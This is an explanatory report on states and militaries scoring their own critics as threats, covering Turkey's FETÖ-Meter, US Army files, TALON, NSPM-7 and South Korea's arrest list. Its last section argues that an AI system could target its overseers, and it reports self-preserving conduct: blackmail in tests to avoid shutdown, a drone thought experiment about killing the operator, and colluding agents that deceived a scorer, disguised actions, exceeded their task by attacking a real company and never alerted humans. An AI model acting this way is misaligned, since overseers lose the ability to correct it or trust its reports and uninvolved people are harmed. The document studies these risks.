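The reported tools look for deception, not disloyalty, but they can still flag a critic. If an examiner asks an engineer whether she has discussed the system's faults with anyone outside the agency, she may be nervous because an honest answer could end her career. Software that treats signs of stress as signs of lying would count her nervousness against her.

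### Lawmakers who oversee the military

A member of a defence committee meets foreign officials, handles secrets and sometimes tries to cancel weapons programmes. These are all legitimate parts of the job, but each could add to a threat score.

Governments treated lawmakers as threats long before they had software to help. Defending Rights &amp; Dissent's *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026), a briefing from an American civil liberties group, describes how the bureau that became the FBI spied on members of Congress in the 1920s who had criticised the government over Teapot Dome, a scandal in which the interior secretary took bribes to lease out the Navy's oil reserves. Revelations of the spying helped persuade the attorney general, Harlan Fiske Stone, to attempt the bureau's first reform in 1924.

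Suspicion of a politician can also be justified. *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, by the American law firm Holtzman Vogel, reports that prosecutors won a conviction in May 2026 against David Rivera, a former member of the House of Representatives. Rivera had secretly lobbied for Venezuelan interests tied to Nicolás Maduro's government, and prosecutors alleged that he received millions of dollars for it. His foreign contacts were a real clue, but a count of them alone could not have distinguished him from a politician who met Venezuelans to negotiate.

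Neither account mentions AI. The argument that a lawmaker would score highly is based on how scoring works, and it has less direct evidence than the argument for academics or engineers.

### What NSPM-7 says about beliefs

No official American definition of a threat names lawmakers, professors or engineers. But since September 2025 the government has given more attention to political motives and foreign connections, and a scoring system could use both as proxies for threat.

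NSPM-7, President Trump's memorandum on political violence, describes beliefs such as "anti-capitalism" as "common threads animating this violent conduct" (White House, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*, 2025). That is a claim about people who have already turned to violence, and the text does not call everyone who shares their views a threat. Press accounts often make the memorandum sound broader. Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show*, for example, says it directs law enforcement to treat such beliefs as indicators of domestic terrorism.

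The memorandum has other limits. Trump addressed it to the attorney general and the secretaries of state, the treasury and homeland security, but not to the Pentagon. Agencies must follow existing law in carrying it out. The attorney general can recommend a group for designation as a domestic terrorist organisation only if its members' activities meet the statutory definition, which requires crimes dangerous to human life.

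The White House says in its fact sheet that the administration aims "to stop political violence before it occurs". Trump signed the memorandum two weeks after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated, and the fact sheet also cites two attempts on Trump's life in 2024. The Justice Department has strenuously denied that its work under the memorandum infringes free speech. Preventing an attack requires spotting it in advance, so even a government with no interest in its critics would need indirect signs of who might commit one.

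The list of beliefs is more worrying because of a later clause in the memorandum, where Trump told the attorney general to issue guidance identifying any "behaviors, fact patterns, recurrent motivations, or other indicia" shared by organisations that coordinate political violence. The phrase "recurrent motivations" also appears shortly before the list of beliefs. An official drafting the guidance could reasonably start from that list, and the government would then be using a description of violent people to search for them.

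Searching for anti-capitalists would be a very poor way to find people who are planning political violence. Suppose 1,000 people are planning violence and all of them are strongly anti-capitalist, but so are 10 million people who are not. The search would find all 1,000, but only about one in 10,000 of the people it found would be dangerous.

The guidance must also cover a wide range of conduct. Trump's list of "politically motivated terrorist acts" includes assault and threats of violence, but also trespass and civil disorder, terms that could describe a university sit-in. The list is much broader than the statutory definition used to designate groups.

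Critics see the breadth as deliberate. Defending Rights & Dissent calls the memorandum a blueprint for turning counterterrorism agencies against the president's domestic opponents. It also says that Trump's 2026 counterterrorism strategy kept "left-wing" and "anarchist" extremism as categories but removed the long-standing equivalents for the right. If that is right, two people who behaved the same way could receive different scores because of their politics. ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argues that the memorandum adds nonprofits and activists to what Trump calls the "enemy within", which it says already included parts of academia.

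Agencies' use of the memorandum is better evidence than either side's description of it. Records obtained by the watchdog group American Oversight show that the FBI has set up an NSPM-7 Joint Mission Center, whose staff include 13 employees of the tax service. Talking Points Memo also reports that homeland security agents in Minneapolis cited the memorandum when they used undercover officers and financial investigations to watch unions, churches and other groups protesting an immigration operation. The heavily redacted records do not reveal how officials choose whom to investigate, and the Talking Points Memo article does not mention AI.

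### The FBI's request for predictive AI

The FBI is turning to AI to identify threats and act on them faster, its deputy director, Christopher Raia, said in CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*. This might involve the kind of software its Threat Screening Center asked companies for in March 2026, which would automate repetitive work with large amounts of data. Predictive modelling was one of the six requirements.

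The NSPM-7 mentioned in the request is probably, as Reason notes, the 2017 directive, which expanded the sharing of information about people and groups on watch lists, and not the 2025 memorandum. Yet the magazine also quotes the request as evidence that the centre is carrying out the 2025 memorandum. In the quoted sentence, the centre traces its role in supporting law enforcement to a 2003 directive "and more recently, National Security Presidential Memorandum 7". The 2017 directive fits that description at least as well. The centre may also be working on the 2025 memorandum, but the request is weak evidence that anyone plans to combine that memorandum with predictive AI.

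The two could still become connected without anyone deciding to connect them. The software would match new data against existing records, so if officials began adding political activists to those records, it would start finding people who resembled activists. Lavender reportedly picked out civil defence workers in a similar way because the Israeli army had chosen its examples loosely.

### Foreign influence and domestic opposition

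The Justice Department has also changed how it uses two laws on foreign influence. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, party, company or individual to register and disclose that work. The other, Section 951, makes it a crime to act for a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general.

In February 2025, the department limited criminal cases under these laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage, as Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement* reports. Seven months later, NSPM-7 made FARA a priority again for nonprofits and for American citizens with close foreign ties, according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025*, a specialist legal review. The memorandum's text refers to people and organisations engaged in FARA violations or in money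 laundering that supports domestic terrorism, so having a foreign friend or funder is not enough.

On 16 September 2026, the Justice Department publicly warned that unregistered foreign agents could be prosecuted, whether or not they were American citizens. The department said the laws help to stop foreign governments from using covert means to "illegally influence public debate, suborn sedition, or interfere with official proceedings", according to a law firm's alert, Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026). The warning also acknowledged First Amendment freedoms. Wiley treated it as a reminder that might signal more enforcement, while the description of a Just Security podcast by Aaron and Hickey (2026), *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, calls the announcement unusual.

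Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, argues that the warning's real targets are people who oppose AI and data centres. Two days before the warning, Trump had posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against both and that only China was happy about it. In June, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, had asked the department to investigate Chinese influence on the data-centre debate. Klippenstein quotes the warning's references to "public demonstrations" and to people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power", but accepts that it does not identify any particular protests. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), a letter from activists, treats the same warning as an attack on people who oppose the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba.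 Two groups with different causes each saw themselves as the target, which suggests that the wording was vague.

Klippenstein summarises the laws as requiring anybody who publicly furthers a foreign power's goals to notify the government, but they apply only to people who act as agents of a foreign principal. A woman who opposes a data centre because she expects it to raise her electricity bill does not become a Chinese agent just because her opposition pleases the Chinese government.

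Software could easily confuse agreeing with a foreign government with working for it. Cotton's concern about covert Chinese funding may be justified, and investigators could test it by tracing payments and instructions, but a language model that reads only public posts has access to neither. If the system scores people on whether they agree with a foreign government, a paid agent and an angry neighbour who post the same opinion will get the same score. An academic who wants the war with Iran to end or an engineer who wants limits on military AI might get that score too.

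The definition of power to disrupt can also widen. AI industry groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, alongside dams and nuclear facilities. In an August 2026 report, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the designation, arguing that other essential services now depend on AI. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, cites unnamed sources who say that it would mostly increase surveillance of AI's critics. That prediction is hard to check, and Boguslaw also wrote Reason's article on the FBI request. But under a formula like the ministry's, the designation could raise some people's scores even if they seemed no more hostile than before. A protester who blocked the entrance to a data centre would be obstructing national infrastructure, and an engineer who could shut down an AI system could shut down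 part of that infrastructure.

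## Have armed forces listed their own country's politicians, academics or officers before?

Armed forces in several countries have listed their own citizens as possible threats, most of them without scoring anyone. The US Army kept paper and computer files on protesters, a Dutch army unit wrote reports on social media activity, and a South Korean commander read out names over the phone. Turkey's navy, however, gave its officers threat scores and used the scores to dismiss them, which makes its system the closest known precedent for the ministry's imagined list.

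### Turkey's FETÖ-Meter

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. Soldiers occupied bridges in Istanbul and bombed parliament, and about 250 people died. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in the United States. Gülen's movement, which the government calls the Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation (FETÖ), denied involvement.

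The military said that 8,651 soldiers, about 1.5% of its personnel, took part in the coup attempt. The government believed that many more of Gülen's followers were still hiding in the ranks. Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, who ran the navy's personnel department, designed a system to find them, which became known as the FETÖ-Meter. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021), a study for the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes it as an algorithm in Excel. Yaycı called it a "decision support program".

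In September 2016 the navy opened a special unit to run the system. Yaycı picked the staff from people close to him or from officers who had been defendants in the Ergenekon and Balyoz cases, two mass trials of alleged coup plotters some years earlier. The government now says Gülen's followers fabricated those cases. The former defendants may have known the movement's methods well, but they also had a grudge against it.

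The system seems to have been much simpler than artificial intelligence, although the foreword to the Statewatch study calls it that. People chose the criteria and decided how many points each was worth, and the spreadsheet added up each officer's points. Outsiders know how it worked because Nedim Şener, a pro-government journalist, printed the scorecard in a 2018 book, and Yaycı confirmed that it was genuine.

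That card has 58 main criteria and more than 200 sub-criteria. One main criterion, for example, is an officer's conduct during the coup attempt, and the points depend on whether the officer took part or merely came under suspicion. The list kept growing, which probably explains why published counts differ. The journalist Cevheri Güven, writing for Turkish Minute, a news site run by exiles, counted 78 main criteria and 253 secondary ones. Yaycı himself spoke of 97 and about 290. These are some of the entries on the published card:

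| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Using or downloading ByLock, an encrypted messaging app | 4.000 |
| Taking part in the coup attempt, or coming under suspicion of it | 1.800–3.000 |
| Having a relative whom the government dismissed by emergency decree | 0.050–2.500 |
| Having an account at Bank Asya, a bank linked to the movement | 0.050–2.000 |
| Unusual changes in foreign-language exam marks | 0.800–1.500 |
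| High evaluations from superiors | 0.200–0.600 |
| Serving as a military attaché, at NATO or in another post abroad | 0.100–0.300 |
| Marrying within six months, with little or no engagement | 0.050 |
| A doctorate whose supervisor or examiner the state later dismissed or prosecuted | 0.015–0.030 |

An officer who had used the app could score more than one who had joined the coup. Success also counts as suspicious on the card, because the government believes that the movement stole exam papers, put its members on recruitment boards and helped them win promotion. If that is right, many secret followers would have had excellent records, but so would many good officers with no link to the movement.

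A hypothetical officer might have graduated near the top of the class, earned an early promotion and high evaluations, trained for the general staff, taught at a military school, assisted a senior commander and served at NATO. If the points simply add up, these seven achievements would score between 0.9 and 3.1. Under the card, the navy would monitor anyone scoring below 1, investigate those between 1 and 2, suspend or dismiss those between 2 and 3, and dismiss everyone with 3 or more. With a score of 3.1, the officer would lose the job without any known link to Gülen.

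Güven instead gives four points as the threshold at which the system identified a person as a suspect who could face dismissal and prosecution. The card's threshold of three is better supported because Yaycı vouched for the card, although a later version may have used four. A low score offered little protection. Şener wrote that it was almost impossible to score zero, and that someone who did could still face investigation.

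An officer could gain as many as 2.5 points for having a dismissed relative, which was enough by itself to get the officer suspended or dismissed. That dismissal would then add points to other relatives' scores. Relatives' bank accounts, donations, jobs and union memberships counted too. The government had closed many of the organisations involved by decree after the coup attempt, so people gained points for having joined or donated to them while they were legal.

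Güven describes a doctorate as grounds for suspicion, but the card gives each doctorate only 0.03 points, a hundredth of the dismissal threshold. Studying at Purdue or Old Dominion, two American universities where many Turkish officers took degrees, could add up to 0.45 points, and a NATO post up to 0.3. Small items like these mattered mainly in combination. One former officer showed Turkut and Yıldız the navy's reasons for dismissing him, which included international missions, work on interview committees, high marks from commanders the navy linked to the movement, and a "suspicious marriage process".

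The mainstream Turkish press also reported that the military was counting foreign service against people. Babacan's Hürriyet Daily News article, *Software to identify Gülenists within the military*, described scoring software that marked officers down for extra foreign missions, fast promotions and "conspicuous exam grades". The software sorted officers into green, yellow and red, and officials would investigate anyone marked yellow or red.

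### How many people lost their jobs

The system covered far more people than the navy employs. Daily Sabah's *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018), an article in a pro-government newspaper, reports that it covered 810,000 serving and retired officers and their relatives. The relatives included spouses and children, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish navy algorithm detects 4,500 allegedly Gülen-linked officers among 800,000 profiled*. Sixteen ministries and 25 other public bodies supplied records. Yaycı said the records were easy to get because a written request was enough. Turkut and Yıldız argue that no law gave the unit this power and that it had only an order from the navy's commander.

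Out of the 810,000, the system identified 4,500 suspects in the navy, along with 600 civilians whom the government accuses of secretly directing officers. Nobody has published a test showing how many of the 4,500 followed Gülen. Testing this would be hard because the movement had no public membership list and most of the accused denied belonging to it.

Estimates of how many dismissals were due to the FETÖ-Meter vary widely. Turkut and Yıldız attribute all 20,311 military dismissals up to 2020 to it, "without exception", while Statewatch (2021), in its press release about the same study, says at least 13,000. Both figures are probably too high, because the navy's unit opened only in September 2016, after the first mass dismissals, and Al-Monitor reported in March 2019 that the army was only then about to join the navy in using the algorithm. The army also had its own system, SORI. Güven gives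 a more specific and believable figure, connecting the software to 2,620 of the 3,934 people expelled from the navy by December 2020, or about two-thirds.

Turkut and Yıldız based much of their study on interviews with ten former naval officers, none of whom faced charges of involvement in the coup attempt. Almost half had been outside Turkey that night, and several had been at sea in submarines. One said the navy had asked the intelligence service whether he and about 2,000 others had used the ByLock app, then dismissed him before it got an answer. The service later replied that it had found no trace of ByLock on his phone. Another said his file listed a Bank Asya account in 2017, although the bank had closed in July 2016.

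These interviews cannot show how common such errors were, because Turkut and Yıldız found the ten interviewees through personal contacts and referrals from other participants. All ten had lost their jobs and their appeals and now live in Europe as refugees or asylum seekers, so they had strong reasons to make the system look bad. Some of what they said was hearsay. Two said the navy treated keeping a disabled baby as a sign of religious loyalty to Gülen, but both were repeating what a superior had told them, and the published card has only a vague entry for abnormal health records.

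One witness, who had worked in the unit for three months, said his job was to copy existing lists of thousands of names into the personnel database, and that some of the people on them were dead. He believed the FETÖ-Meter was built on blacklists that the former defendants had drawn up. Yaycı has partly supported this by saying that he began the work seven or eight years before the coup attempt. If the witness is right, the scores partly served to justify a list that people had already written.

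### The Turkish government's case

The coup attempt was real and gave the government good reason to worry about who remained in the armed forces. Daily Sabah reports that almost all the officers involved denied taking part, and that Gülen had told his followers to disguise themselves. People who hide their membership leave little direct evidence, so investigators had to rely on indirect signs. According to the newspaper, some of the officers the system flagged then helped investigators identify others.

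Turkish courts have accepted some of these signs. The Constitutional Court's *Press release concerning the judgments on applications concerning dismissals* states that proven use of the ByLock app is enough by itself to justify a dismissal. In Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye, which the Turkish court cited, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that using the app could suggest a connection with the movement, but found that Turkey had violated a teacher's rights by convicting him of terrorism largely because he had used it.

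Turkey's Constitutional Court has been stricter about weaker evidence. Its *Press Release concerning the Judgments on the Applicants' Dismissal from Public Office* (2026) covers three people who lost their posts after the coup attempt. The court upheld two of the dismissals because witnesses had personally seen the applicants organise the movement's meetings. It ruled for the third applicant because the evidence consisted of visits and friendships that could have been coincidental. The court did not discuss the FETÖ-Meter, but its reasoning is hard to reconcile with a system that adds up short engagements, good marks and foreign postings, because any of these could easily be a coincidence and several together are still not concrete evidence.

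Dismissed people have had little success with appeals. By May 2021, a special commission reviewing emergency dismissals across the public sector had accepted 14,072 cases and rejected 101,058. Turkish Minute's *European rights court rules Turkey violated fair trial rights over post-coup dismissal* reports that the European Court of Human Rights has since criticised how Turkish judges handled one such case, that of a civilian who worked on information security at the state research council, TÜBİTAK. The FETÖ-Meter played no known part in his dismissal, but the navy's scorecard gave officers up to one point for having a relative who worked at TÜBİTAK.

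### Did the FETÖ-Meter flag its own developers?

Adem Yavuz Arslan, a Turkish journalist in exile, claims that the system listed one of its own developers. In the account that Güven published, Arslan says that Yaycı had an intelligence sergeant, Mahmut Taşçı, develop the software. Taşçı supposedly worked on it for months before it identified him as a suspect and the navy expelled him. Arslan also applied the published criteria to Yaycı and got a score of 5.8, well above either threshold. Arslan says that the system flagged a colonel too, but that someone removed the colonel from the list. He believes that the real purpose was to remake the armed forces politically, and that officers who favoured closer ties with Russia and China escaped the usual consequences.

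No Turkish source appears to confirm what Arslan says about the sergeant, and he is a committed opponent of the government. If his account is true, it would be the closest known case of a military scoring system being used against its own developer. Arslan calculated Yaycı's score himself, and there is no sign that the navy ever did. But a high score would not be surprising, because the card adds points for the kind of career that leads to the rank of admiral.

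Yaycı fell from favour, apparently for other reasons. Erdoğan moved him to a desk job in May 2020 and he resigned (Turkish Minute's *Turkish admiral behind Libya accord, post-coup purge in navy resigns after reassignment*). In his resignation letter he blamed lies and slander, and said he was the victim of a plot like those Gülen's followers used to stage (Duvar English's *Rear admiral who resigned after Erdoğan's demotion says he was set up*).

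The dismissals continued without Yaycı. In April 2021 the defence minister said that the armed forces had dismissed 21,650 people since the coup attempt and were processing another 3,157. That is far more than the 8,651 soldiers who took part in the attempt. There is no public record of a court or minister ending the FETÖ-Meter. On the tenth anniversary of the coup attempt, Yeni Akit's *Müstafi Tümamiral Cihat Yaycı’dan önemli uyarı* (2026) introduced Yaycı as the FETÖ-Meter's inventor and quoted him calling the movement Turkey's fundamental security problem.

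### The US Army's files on civilians

The US Army began CONUS Intel, its Vietnam-era domestic intelligence programme, after the government sent troops into Detroit and other cities during the riots of the 1960s. Commanders wanted to know where they might have to go next. Army intelligence started to collect information about local leaders and organisations, then about almost anyone who organised a protest. The Army opened files on people even if they had not broken the law or supported violence.

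Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, revealed the programme in the *Washington Monthly* in January 1970. He described a booklet, known among intelligence staff as the "blacklist", with profiles of people and organisations that might "cause trouble for the Army". That test is much looser than being a danger to the country, so a senator who wanted to cut the Army's budget could meet it. The Army also kept a computer data bank at Fort Holabird in Maryland, where staff could look up people and incidents, but it did not score anyone.

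In December 1970 a former Army agent, John O'Brien, said that military intelligence in Illinois had watched Adlai Stevenson III, who had just won a seat in the Senate, and Abner Mikva, a member of the House of Representatives. He also named Otto Kerner, a federal judge and former governor. The secretary of the Army denied the claim. Agents used the surveillance files, which were mostly a watch list, to decide which meetings to attend and which groups to infiltrate.

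The Army promised to destroy the Fort Holabird data bank soon after Pyle's article appeared, but in July 1970 he reported that the Army still had other records, including a second data bank. Senator Sam Ervin, who chaired a subcommittee on constitutional rights, held public hearings in early 1971. That March the Pentagon restricted the collection of information about people with no connection to the Defense Department. A few years later the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into abuses by the intelligence agencies, documented the programme in more detail.

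Neither inquiry led to a law specifically banning the practice. Ervin proposed one, but Congress never passed it. In Laird v. Tatum, the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by people who objected to the surveillance. The main new protection was therefore a rule the Pentagon had written for itself.

### The Pentagon's TALON database

The rule was still in force in 2003, when the Pentagon set up TALON (Threat and Local Observation Notice), a department-wide database of possible threats to its bases and staff. After the attacks of September 2001, the department wanted people to report anything suspicious quickly, even if nobody had checked it. This made some sense as a way to catch early signs of an attack, but it also filled the database with rumours and harmless events.

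In December 2005 NBC News obtained part of the TALON database and found dozens of anti-war meetings and protests in it. One was a gathering at a Quaker meeting house in Florida to plan a protest against military recruitment in schools. Documents later released to the ACLU showed that TALON had held about 13,000 reports, at least 186 of them about protests against the military. One of these listed a student demonstration against recruiters at the University of California, Santa Cruz, as a credible threat.

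Protests made up less than 2% of the reports in TALON, and most entries concerned events rather than particular people. There is no public evidence that TALON listed members of Congress. The Pentagon acknowledged it had kept some reports it should have deleted, ordered staff to remove them and retrained its analysts. It closed TALON in September 2007. Officials said the number of reports had fallen and the database was no longer useful enough, and they arranged for the FBI to receive future reports.

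### British and Dutch monitoring during the pandemic

The 77th Brigade is a British Army unit that specialises in influencing people and countering hostile propaganda. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the head of the armed forces said publicly that the brigade was helping the government deal with false information. In January 2023 Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, published an account by a former member of the brigade who said this work had turned into monitoring the public. He said soldiers collected posts by ordinary people who were frightened or criticised government policy.

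British soldiers were not supposed to monitor British citizens in this way. The former member said that his unit got round this by assuming that an account might belong to a foreign agent unless the profile gave a real name and nationality. If he is right, the unit monitored many critics simply because their profiles did not give their nationality.

The claim rests mainly on one anonymous witness. The government said that its units had looked at general trends in public posts and had not targeted individuals. Big Brother Watch found documents that mentioned prominent critics, including the Conservative MP David Davis, but they came from civilian units elsewhere in government. Press reports have often failed to distinguish these units from the army's. There is fairly strong evidence that the British state kept records of what politicians and academics said about the pandemic, but only weak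 evidence that the army did so. No list of people compiled by the brigade has become public, and nobody is known to have been punished because of its work.

The Dutch case is better documented. In March 2020 the Royal Netherlands Army set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, partly to practise gathering and analysing information during a real crisis. Its staff studied how the pandemic might cause unrest, and their reports covered groups such as Viruswaarheid, which campaigned against lockdown rules. The staff used publicly available online material, but the army had no legal authority to collect personal information about Dutch citizens for this purpose.

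In November 2020, the newspaper NRC revealed what the centre was doing, and the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, stopped its data collection within weeks. An independent committee concluded in January 2023 that the work had no legal basis. There is no evidence that anyone in the government ordered the army to find critics. The officers were looking for possible unrest, and people who opposed government policy were an obvious group to examine.

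### South Korea's arrest list

South Korea's list was much shorter than any of these, but it was a target list, and soldiers were supposed to act on it within hours. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, saying he needed to remove "anti-state forces" sympathetic to North Korea. Hong Jang-won, then deputy head of the national intelligence service, later testified that Yoon called him that night. Hong then phoned Yeo In-hyung, who ran the military's counterintelligence command, and Yeo read him a list of names and asked for help finding the people on it.

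When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it found that the defence minister had told Yeo to locate 14 people so that the military could arrest them if necessary. They included the speaker of the National Assembly, a former chief justice and the leaders of political parties, among them Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's own party. KEYT reported that the judge at Yoon's criminal trial later cited the attempt to arrest Han and the leader of the opposition as evidence of what Yoon intended.

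These names could be chosen without a formula, because the people on the list had a lot of power to obstruct Yoon and several were using it. The opposition had a majority in the assembly and, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), had blocked the government's bills and started impeachment proceedings against numerous officials. Yoon said he had only meant to send a warning, but the Constitutional Court rejected that argument. Investigators also found a notebook belonging to Noh Sang-won, a retired intelligence commander, that reportedly marked hundreds of people for "collection". How far it reflected an official plan is disputed.

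The military did not arrest anyone on the list. Lawmakers got into the assembly building and voted to end martial law while large crowds protested outside. Some soldiers were slow to follow orders. Martial law lasted about six hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *S. Korea's ex-president Yoon jailed for life over insurrection* (2026).

In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. DW reported that the presiding judge found him guilty of using security forces to try to take over the assembly and detain politicians. Yoon appealed, and in June the prosecution again asked for the death penalty (The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon on insurrection charges* (2026)).

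The courts have also punished the officers who were supposed to carry out the arrests. In September 2026 the same district court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison, and Yeo received the longest sentence. It found that they had sent troops to the assembly and the election commission and organised teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

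Yoon and Yeo were also tried over drones that South Korea secretly flew over Pyongyang in October 2024. Prosecutors said Yoon wanted to provoke North Korea and create an excuse for martial law. One of the drones crashed, and prosecutors said this leaked military secrets, which Yeo's command was supposed to protect. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court sentenced Yoon to 23 years and Yeo to ten, on charges of harming the country's military interests or helping the enemy (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)).

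## Could an AI system reach such a list without being asked?

In all of these cases, people chose the names or the criteria. An AI system might also list critics when no one has chosen either, because critics could stop it from doing the job its operators gave it.

Suppose the ministry gives a system the goal of protecting the military's ability to act. Anyone who can switch the system off, retrain it or cut its funding can stop it from pursuing that goal. A system that plans well will allow for this, as it would for bad weather or enemy air defences. It may therefore treat these people as obstacles and, if its job is to rank threats, include them in the ranking.

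Very different goals can lead an AI system to the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, a pattern AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. The system could therefore reach such a list without fearing being switched off or disliking its engineers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 90% chance of success if nobody interferes, and that there is a 30% chance somebody stops it. Its overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. If putting its overseers on a watch list cut the chance of interference to 10%, its overall chance would rise to 81%. A system that compared plans only by their chance of success would choose the plan with the watch list. If its designers had also made it subtract a penalty for acting against its overseers, any penalty above 18 percentage points would reverse the choice.

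Developers come first in this reasoning because they can switch the system off or retrain it immediately. Lawmakers can cut its funding, but that takes a vote and perhaps a year. Academics can usually interfere only by persuading somebody else. The ministry's scoring formula instead ranked the senator above the engineer because it measured power over military programmes in general. An engineer at the top of a list would be weak evidence that the software was treating threats to itself as threats to the country, since ordinary insider-threat rules might also put her there.

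The argument relies on two assumptions that are false for most existing scoring software. First, the system must keep pursuing a goal over time, whereas SKYNET and the FETÖ-Meter only turned each person's records into a number. Second, it must have information about who can intervene. A program trained on phone records has no information about parliamentary committees, but a language model's training data includes text about them, and a model with access to the ministry's email could identify the committees' members and the engineers who maintain the system.

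The system also needs some freedom to act or recommend. Recommending may be enough, because a system that can only suggest names still has a lot of influence if officers approve each one in 20 seconds, as they reportedly did with Lavender. Finally, the system must not have learned anything else in training that outweighs the goal. Developers try to train models to accept correction, so this last condition depends largely on how well that training works.

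### The Air Force drone story

The best-known military version of this argument comes from a report of a simulated test that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described the test to a conference in London. In his account, an AI drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. The Irish Times (2023) quoted Hamilton as saying that the operator "was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". After its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give it orders.

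On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, published a correction. Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, as Tuquero (2023) reported in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*. He and an Air Force spokesperson both denied that a simulation had taken place, and he said that the Air Force had never tested armed AI in this way. Full Fact could not establish who had devised the thought experiment (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

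Hamilton still stood by the reasoning, saying the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome". In Undark's article *The Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, RAND Corporation researcher Benjamin Boudreaux raised a more ordinary worry, that such systems are "brittle and unreliable" and that their effects in complex settings are hard to predict.

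The story illustrates the obstacle argument well but is not evidence for it. The idea was already familiar from much older fiction. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes HAL, the computer that kills its crew in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey* because it regards them as a threat to its mission.

The part about the tower is the most useful for a ministry. The trainers had ruled out one way of getting around the operator, but the operator was still an obstacle. If a ministry merely forbade its system to list the engineers, it might give their fault reports less weight instead.

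### How AI systems have acted against their operators

Experiments with real models provide better evidence. In June 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email account. As Graves (2026) describes in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, the messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and intended to switch Claude off that afternoon. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies, and most showed some tendency to blackmail.

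Claude had worked out from ordinary office messages who could stop it, and the obstacle argument depends on a model knowing this. But the researchers had planted both the threat and the means of blackmail. Only one person in the test posed a threat to the model, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would rank thousands of people.

Later models have done much better. Graves notes that in May 2026 Anthropic reported a blackmail rate "near zero" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company attributes the earlier behaviour to stories in Claude's training data about AI systems resisting shutdown. Teaching models the reasons for good behaviour worked far better than showing them examples of it, which had little effect.

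In a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

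These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual cybersecurity filters.

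The agents treated the automated scorer as their main obstacle. They expected it to read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Many hoped that Hugging Face's data would reveal how it worked. The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents. About 7% of the records contained actions that agents had disguised, although the investigators saw only small trials of disguise.

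The agents had spent days trying to defeat a scorer that read their records, but OpenAI was not using one. A system that made the same kind of mistake about people could list an engineer who did not intend to switch it off.

Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

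This supports part of the obstacle argument. The agents pursued a goal for days, and some passed their work to others when their time was running out. Some also agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the others useful information, so they were not simply trying to survive. They seemed more willing to deceive software than people, and only rarely reasoned about how to avoid being detected by humans. When one agent suggested emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent dropped it.

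The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their account. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

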